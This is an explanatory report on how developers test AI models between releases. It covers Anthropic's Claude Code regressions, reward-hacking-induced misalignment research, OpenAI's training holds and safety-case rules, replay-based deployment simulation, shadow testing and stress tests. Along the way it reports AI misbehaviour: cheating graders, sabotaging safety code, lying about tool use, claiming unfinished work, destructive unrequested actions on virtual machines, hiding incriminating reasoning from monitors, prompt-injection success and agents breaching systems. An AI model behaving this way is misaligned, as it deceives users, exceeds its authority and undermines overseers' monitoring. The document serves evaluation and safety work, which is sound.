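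### Prompts and settings

Anthropic received a similar run of complaints in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes. This time they were changes to the products built on the serving layer, mainly Claude Code, while the serving layer itself was working properly.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users minded the drop in intelligence more than Anthropic had expected, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

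On 26 March, engineers released a change to save users money when they resumed an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff had not caught the bug before release.

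A tester who starts a fresh session for each task would never trigger this bug, because it appears only after a session has been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

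The third change was a line added to the system prompt because Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. After users complained, engineers ran broader evaluations while removing prompt lines one at a time, and one evaluation showed that this line reduced performance by 3 per cent. They removed it on 20 April, four days after its release.

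The effects of that line would have been hard to predict, because a limit on words doesn't look like a change to programming ability. It also affected models it wasn't written for, and the drop was 3 per cent for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. Changes that might make the model less capable will also go through an observation period and a gradual release.

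According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic missed the faults partly because its staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public's. The company has promised that more of them will use the exact public build. InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from investigating first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but her method is useful for comparing versions, because counting what an agent does before it edits a file can reveal a change that doesn't show in the final score, especially if the agent recovers well from its mistakes.

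### Retesting more than the changed skill

A developer that adds a line to a prompt can at least remove it and run the tests again. But further training may alter any of the weights, and no one can tell from the weights which behaviours have changed. Testing only the skill that was trained can miss the most important effects.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the company's real programming environments that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but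 it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

The researchers chose vulnerable environments and supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often normal training goes wrong. It does show how two sensible tests can miss the problem. Programming scores would rise because cheating earns points, and a safety test made up of conversations would find nothing wrong. A developer who changes a reward therefore needs to test behaviour beyond the trained skill, in agent tasks as well as in chat.

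OpenAI cancelled the release of a model after finding regressions of this kind. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal in September 2026. She said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pressing on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. A test confined to programming or mathematics would have been unlikely to reveal either fault.

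OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. The results so far may suggest what to look for in the new models, but each will still need the full set of tests.

### Smaller runs before large ones

A new training method or architecture has no tested predecessor, so the developer has little to compare it with. The developer can start with small runs, which take little compute to repeat and do less harm if they go wrong. These runs can show whether training is stable, whether the model finds ways to cheat its graders, and whether the monitoring software works.

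In August 2026, OpenAI held back a large run to collect this kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two reasons for greater caution. One was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in OpenAI's risk framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks while it hardened and attacked its own research systems. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI later wrote that this hold had lasted until 28 August. During the hold, researchers used smaller training runs and evaluations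 to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend.

The hold ended ten days after it was announced. That is enough time to find and fix common faults, but small runs have limits that extra time doesn't remove. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time will complete 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent, of its attempts. In 50 attempts, testers will more likely than not see no complete break-in. If a larger run raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model will complete 36 per cent of its attempts. Testers can get an earlier warning by measuring each step separately, if they know what the steps are.

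Small runs may also make safeguards look better than they are. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. A monitor that catches every problem in a small run may therefore miss some in a large one.

For this reason, developers also test checkpoints during the large run. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o, released in 2024. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions from different stages of training, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access that can include checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded the model for working against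 its developers, thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Testing only the finished model might not reveal this, because a model may have learned a habit it rarely displays. However, thezvi considers the agreed access well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

A clean checkpoint is a reason to continue training, but it doesn't count as a pass for the final model.

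### Conditions for continuing a run

Testing during training is of little use if nobody has decided what result would stop the run. OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, propose that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that the argument can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

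The documentation would begin with the training material. People and AI agents review the data and tasks for flaws that would let a model earn points by cheating, and adjust the graders to penalise cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set a rate that would block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't have access to the model's written reasoning. Otherwise training could teach the model to write reasoning that the grader scores highly, which would make the reasoning less informative for monitoring.

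According to 卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also require a colleague who didn't write the safety case to look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

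An approved run can still be paused. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the training software pauses the run automatically. The developer must also have a plan ready for pausing every run that relies on the safety case if someone discovers a problem that could undermine it, such as a new security hole. Help Net Security describes a stricter version of the alert rule that OpenAI had announced in August. Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

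These rules are more specific than a general promise to train carefully, but OpenAI wrote them for itself and was still putting them into effect when it published them. They cover only reinforcement learning, so tests are still needed before internal or public use. thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Blocked attempts matter when deciding whether to continue because they reveal as much about the model's behaviour as successful ones.

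### When the rules require a new assessment

Developers' frameworks usually tie assessments to stages of a model's life. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, compared early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that developers typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. OpenAI now divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The weights may not change in such a move, but more people use the model and it can reach more systems.

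Other rules depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a model that reaches the "High" level in a risk area only after sufficiently reducing the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also sufficiently reduce those risks during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. So the developer has to measure dangerous capabilities before training ends to know when the stricter rule applies.

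In late 2026, OpenAI suggested requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could make a model far more capable by giving it much more time to think, without changing its perplexity. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations.

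Laws add further reasons to reassess a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier models. It covers models in public use. For the risk that a model might evade human oversight, it also covers some models that only staff can use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must check at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need an update. It must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or if a new integration increases the risk. A new tool can therefore require a new assessment even if the weights haven't changed.

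The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the Act, also lets them do less when a model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. For the risk in question, the developer must find no materially different way in which harm could occur, and the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick tests of the relevant abilities. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could reasonably increase the risk. A developer that meets these conditions can, for example, skip evaluation by independent outsiders.

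The US Space Force's rules for shortening tests of similar hardware are stricter in that they also require the same manufacturer, facility and tools. Equal scores are rather weak evidence that two models are alike, as the Mistral-7B runs with different seeds showed. A developer that moves the same weights to new serving software can compare the outputs token by token. Matching outputs are a much better reason to keep earlier results than a similar score from a newly trained model.

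## Reproducing deployment by replaying real use

A model's failure rate on handwritten prompts is a poor estimate of its failure rate in use, because nobody knows how many real conversations resemble the prompts. Replaying recorded conversations solves this problem, because they contain each kind of request in the proportion people make it. OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues describe it in detail.

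### From old conversations to a forecast

Let Y be the model in use and X the candidate. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which is the conversation prefix, and discard everything after it. Software has already removed names and other identifying details.
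2. X answers the last message of each prefix, in an environment that resembles the live service as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list, fix a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and have a grading model label every answer. The share of answers it flags is the forecast.
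5. After release, the same graders label a sample of X's real answers, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, a user might ask Y for the populations of three cities and then for their total. The prefix contains both questions and Y's first answer, and X writes only the second answer. If X opens the browser to add the numbers and presents this as a search, the grader for calculator hacking should flag it.

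The candidate model writes new answers during replay, so replay can reveal a fault that the old conversations don't contain. For example, calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found that the audit would have exposed the behaviour before release. They treat this as limited evidence because it concerns only one, fairly common fault.

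The graders have to stay fixed because researchers who reworded a grader's prompt after seeing the real rate could unintentionally make their forecast look more accurate. Fixed graders can still be wrong. If a grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast.

### Measuring the error

Williams and colleagues write r(X→Y) for the rate of a given misbehaviour when X answers prefixes from Y's conversations. The arrow runs from the model that writes the answers to the model that supplied the conversations. r(X) is the rate in X's real deployment. They measure the distance between two rates, r₁ and r₂, as a ratio:

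error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

Suppose the grader flags 24 of 200,000 simulated answers, so r(X→Y) is 12 per 100,000. If the real rate is 30 per 100,000, the error is 30/12, or 2.5. If the real rate is 4.8 per 100,000, the error is 12/4.8, which is also 2.5. A perfect forecast has an error of 1.

A ratio is better than a difference for comparing rates of rare misbehaviour. An increase from 12 to 30 cases per 100,000 is only 0.018 percentage points, but it means two and a half times as many users encounter the fault. A ratio is zero or undefined when either count is zero, so the researchers estimate the rate from K cases in N answers as (K + ½)/(N + 1). With no cases in 200,000 answers, the estimated rate is 0.25 per 100,000.

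### What OpenAI tested

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

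The forecasts for each of the last three models are based on its predecessor's conversations and cover 20 categories of misbehaviour, making 60 forecasts in all. Eleven categories concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in early March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They therefore made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome, but used a version of the simulation that didn't exist when OpenAI decided to release the model.

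After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes in the registered comparisons. One had weakened a rival method. The other, a typing error, made the simulation look better by putting GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The results below include both corrections.

### Rises and falls

The simplest question for a developer is whether a fault will become more or less common. One way to answer it is to compare two models' scores on the hard prompts in OpenAI's system cards. These prompts cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases.

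In 13 of these 27, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and the hard prompts did in 7 (54 per cent). The gap was smaller over all 27, where the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right in 84 per cent of the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

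Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model produced any on the hard prompts, so all three comparisons were ties, which count as wrong answers. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without the three ties, the hard prompts would score 7 out of 10 and the other method 9 out of 10.

The 92 per cent also depends on knowing which rates really moved, which a developer doesn't know before release. How often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change is a more useful measure. In the published table, it predicted that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10. In one of those 10, it predicted that GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers about self-harm would fall by more than four-fifths, but the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. A large predicted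 change is a good reason to investigate, but its size may be badly wrong.

### Frequencies

Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates were strongly correlated on a logarithmic scale (r = 0.91). This shows that the simulation can distinguish common faults from rare ones, but the previous model's rates would also do that. Williams and colleagues therefore compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 answers.

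| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

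The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted it to within 5 per cent. Its forecast for inventing facts was less accurate than assuming no change would have been.

Overall, the simulation did not beat that assumption. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and the registered statistical test gave p = 0.66. For this test, the researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count:

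score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N

p is the forecast rate, K is the number of cases in N real answers, and a lower score is better. They then calculated how often the simulation's average advantage would be at least as large as the one observed if each category were equally likely to favour either method.

This score gives common faults much more weight than rare ones, so three categories largely determine the result. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation scored 9.96 units worse on invented facts (one unit is 0.0001), 5.70 worse on calculator hacking, and 9.74 better on lying about tools. It scored about half a unit worse on the other 17 categories combined. A better forecast for calculator hacking alone would have made the two methods almost equal.

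The median error supports the same conclusion. It is about 1.5 for the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, and assuming no change from last month's measurements also gives a median error of about 1.5. OpenAI's headline figure of 1.5 is therefore no evidence that the simulation adds anything to those measurements.

The simulation does better where rates move. It was closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the eleven categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. This split somewhat favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of those eleven categories. But developers most need to know about these larger changes, and a method that always predicts no change can't warn of them.

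Researchers can also forecast frequencies from hard prompts by fitting a line that relates earlier models' scores to their real rates. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than these in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected the calculation after seeing the outcome. The lines were also fragile because each was fitted to three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the hard prompts on non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

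### Why the calculator-hacking forecast was so far off

The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 answers was too low by a factor of 21. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, used as the forecast, would have been too low by a factor of 3.2. Chance in sampling can't explain the miss, because the forecast rate means three or four cases in the 200,000 simulated answers, and the real rate would have produced about 70.

Once X is in use, researchers can find out where an error came from by having X answer prefixes from its own conversations. This gives a third rate, r(X→X), which splits the error in two:

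r(X→Y)/r(X) = [r(X→Y)/r(X→X)] × [r(X→X)/r(X)]

The first factor on the right is the prefix part, where the model and test environment stay the same and the only difference is whose conversations the model continues. The second is the environment part, where the model and conversations stay the same but the test system replaces the live one.

For example, suppose r(X→Y) is 10 per 100,000, r(X→X) is 20 and r(X) is 80. The prefixes make the forecast too low by a factor of 2 and the environment makes it too low by a factor of 4, so the total error is a factor of 8. If r(X→Y) were 40 instead, the prefixes would raise the forecast by a factor of 2, which would partly offset the environment's effect and leave a total error of only a factor of 2. A forecast can therefore be close to the true rate even when both components have large errors, because the errors can offset each other.

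The prefixes caused at most a 2.5-fold error in any GPT-5.4 category. Even if they caused that much error in the calculator-hacking forecast, the environment must have made the forecast at least eight times too low. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated answers with different software from the live service, and they report that they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser, which makes it sensitive to how a test system offers and runs tools.

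Environment errors are easier to deal with than prefix errors because a developer can measure them before release. Y's real rates are already known, so the developer can replay Y on Y's own conversations and compare r(Y→Y) with r(Y). OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in its system card for GPT-5.6 and found a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

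OpenAI also now forecasts the change from the old model to the new one by comparing simulations of both, so that faults in the environment partly cancel out. Suppose the test system halves every rate, so the old model's true rate of 20 appears as 10. If the new model then scores 15, the developer can still predict a rise of 50 per cent, to a true rate of 30. The method fails when the environment affects the two models differently, for instance because only the new one has a behaviour that depends on the browser.

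With this method, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, would produce disallowed sexual content about 40 per cent more often than GPT-5.5, in 0.07 per cent of answers instead of 0.05 per cent. It also predicted about 30 per cent fewer false claims of finished work. It selected these changes with a significance level of 0.1 and no correction for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

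The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. An earlier estimate for the same category was off by a factor of 21, so this result is only as reliable as the repairs to the environment.

There is little evidence yet on how accurate the later forecasts were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned that the pipeline was experimental and sometimes had significant biases. One suspected cause was the removal of personal details, which might cause the grader to flag invented facts where there were none. By the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed the pipeline so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates. A developer can avoid this by keeping a working copy of each pipeline until the real rates are known, even if a better one exists.

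The prefix part is smaller but harder to remove, because nobody has the new model's conversations before it is released. Newer prefixes should help. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, more than a month before GPT-5.4 came out. Williams and colleagues chose a long period for broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

### Agents and simulated tools

Researchers can regenerate a chatbot's answer without consequences because it is only text. Agents are harder to replay because they also delete files, send requests and change databases, and researchers often can't rebuild the systems an agent acted on as they were on the day of the original conversation. If researchers let an unreleased model act on the live systems instead, the test could cause the damage it was supposed to predict.

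Williams and colleagues have another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate asks for a list of files, the simulator writes a plausible list. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the candidate makes the same tool call as the old model, the simulator can return the same result, including a dropped connection or other failure. Unexpected failures often provoke misbehaviour, so it is important to reproduce them. This aid helps less when the candidate takes a different route.
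- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy in an isolated container, where it can run any command that doesn't need a network or other outside system.
- **A searchable database of earlier tool calls and replies.** This shows what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would have returned without changing anything.

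To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated versions of a session's last turn, in random order, and asked which was real. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

A score near 50 per cent shows only that this judge couldn't tell the difference. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42 per cent of the time. The new judge may have been better at spotting simulations.

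Producing the right rate of misbehaviour also matters more than looking real. OpenAI checked the rates by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, and found that they were just about within the error bars of the real ones. It used only sessions for which it had a complete record of the code, so the check doesn't cover work without such a record.

OpenAI has used the method before several releases. OpenAI grades agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. The simulation predicted slightly more misbehaviour for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. For both models, it predicted a rate of 0.01 per cent at level 3. In some of the new cases, GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own, or acted when the user had only asked a question.

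For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more level 3 behaviour than for GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real sessions then found increases of a similar size. In one session, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. The comparison between simulation and real use is the best check so far of a forecast for agents, although OpenAI doesn't give exact rates. Some of the simulation's prefixes came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an advantage that a first public release would lack.

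OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that drop may come from how misbehaviour is detected. For GPT-5.6, the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor still works this way, it will miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

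### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its participants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to let the collectors publish their chats.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer the last message in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from these answers had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to decide a close comparison.

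*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. It found that 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. When given WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 also hacked the calculator about as often as it had in real use, even though the models in the original conversations didn't do this.

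Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 without it, a difference that could be chance. The effect was larger for some faults than for others. In the larger comparison, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which is not surprising, because uncertainty that is missing from a model's answer is hard to detect without its reasoning.

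Public conversations also make it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented conversations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri looks for serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday faults may correlate with serious ones, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. They also warn that GPT-5.4 may judge other OpenAI models too leniently.

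Independent researchers can use WildChat to repeat part of this work, but only OpenAI can compare forecasts with what happens in ChatGPT. All the accuracy figures in this section come from OpenAI's staff.

### Shadow testing

A developer can also test a candidate on requests as they arrive. The live model answers the user, while the candidate receives a copy of the request and writes an answer that the user never sees. Software engineers call this shadow testing and use it for many other kinds of programs too.

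Its main advantage over replay is that the candidate can run on the live service's own software, chips and settings. This would remove much of the environment error, including the kind that Williams and colleagues blame for their largest misses. It could also reveal faults that depend on load, like the one in Anthropic's shortcut for finding the most likely token. The requests are also current, whereas OpenAI's replayed conversations were weeks or months old.

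Shadow testing costs more to operate than replay. Every copied request needs a second answer, and producing it must not delay the answer the user receives. A developer can replay a fixed set of conversations as often as necessary after each repair, but can reuse a live request only by storing it, which raises the same privacy questions as replay.

Tool use is as hard to handle here as in replay. If a user asks an agent to book a flight, the live model and its shadow can't both book it. The developer has to block the shadow's actions or simulate their results, so the shadow is no longer working in the real environment. Even a web search can send information to outsiders, so a model with dangerous abilities needs the same containment as in any other test.

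Replay and shadowing work best in sequence. Replay is cheaper and safer for early candidates, and its results can show which faults to look for. A candidate that passes can then shadow a small share of live traffic, which will show whether the replay environment was accurate. Users don't reply to the candidate's answers in either method, so developers who want to see a whole conversation must simulate the user or give the model to real people.

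### What replay leaves out

OpenAI replays only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all use through Codex or the API. The separate Codex study covers only OpenAI staff. The forecasts therefore leave out much of the use of models with company documents or inside other firms' products. People who refuse to share their data may also talk about different things from those who agree.

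The forecasts of content violations cover the model without the filters around it. OpenAI therefore expected fewer violations in the real service, and it used the forecasts mainly to check for large regressions (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

Replay also stops after one answer, so it can miss small faults that grow over many turns. In real use, each answer affects what the user writes next. If a new model flatters people slightly more than the old one, for example, they may confide in it more, which gives it more chances to encourage dependence. Prefixes from the old model's conversations don't contain those later turns.

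Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement. The error split is also somewhat reassuring. The prefix error never exceeded about 2.5, and it covers at least part of this effect because GPT-5.4's own prefixes include its earlier answers and users' reactions to them. But the conversations date from the second and third weeks after release, when many people had probably not yet changed their habits. Agents are also more likely than chatbots to go off course, since one unusual action can put them in a situation the old model never faced.

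New uses are the hardest to predict. If GPT-5.2 was too weak to manage a company's accounts, few people will have asked it to, so the recorded conversations will contain almost no examples of it, and adding more of the same conversations won't help. Williams and colleagues found only moderate prefix errors between neighbouring GPT-5 models, but they warn against assuming the same for a model with substantially new abilities. A developer can write tests for the uses it expects, or give an early version to a small group, as OpenAI did with its employees. Replay also misses very rare faults, so a developer has to look for those under conditions harsher than ordinary use.

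## Testing under harsher conditions than deployment

Replay tests a candidate model in situations that earlier models have already encountered. To find faults that appear only in rarer situations, testers have to build those situations themselves and make them harder than any they expect in deployment. They can vary at least seven conditions.

| What gets harsher | How testers set the level | What they measure | What it stands for in deployment |
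|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile users | Number of attempts, and whether the attacks adapt to the model's replies | Share of attacks that succeed | Misuse, and malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails |
| Conflicting or impossible goals | Difficulty of the task, strength of the conflict, presence of a forbidden shortcut | Share of runs in which the model breaks a rule | Pressure to finish a job at any cost |
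| Failing tools | Which tools fail, how often, and with what message | False reports, and attempts to get round the failure | Outages and denied access |
| Very long tasks | Hours, steps or tokens allowed | Successes and violations as the run goes on | Abilities and errors that appear only late |
| Many agents at once | Number of agents, and the messages they can exchange | Unrequested contact, and obedience to other agents | Bad instructions that spread from agent to agent |
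| Safeguards removed | Which filters, monitors and instructions are off | Behaviour of the model alone | A safeguard that breaks or that someone gets round |
| Further training by an attacker | Training method, data and budget | Dangerous abilities after training | Altered copies of a model whose weights are public |

The result of a test against attackers means little without the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks, tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts for Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Astra had the same independent chance q of success, then 1 − (1 − q)^15 = 0.085, so q would be about 0.6 per cent and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at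 least once about 45 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and extra attempts on those add little to the chance of success.

Tool failures are easy to stage. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally need a web search, removed the search tool, and counted the final answers that didn't mention the missing tool. Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra.

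On long tasks, the time limit can determine whether a model succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and gave models the goal of taking control of the company's research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With a 24-hour limit, testers would have missed at least half of these successes. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. In a separate study, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power also changes how capable agents appear.

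To test contact between agents, OpenAI gave two models, Sol and Astra, a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board. Messages on the board encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Both models nearly always found the board. Sol engaged with it in 84 per cent of runs and Astra in 27 per cent.

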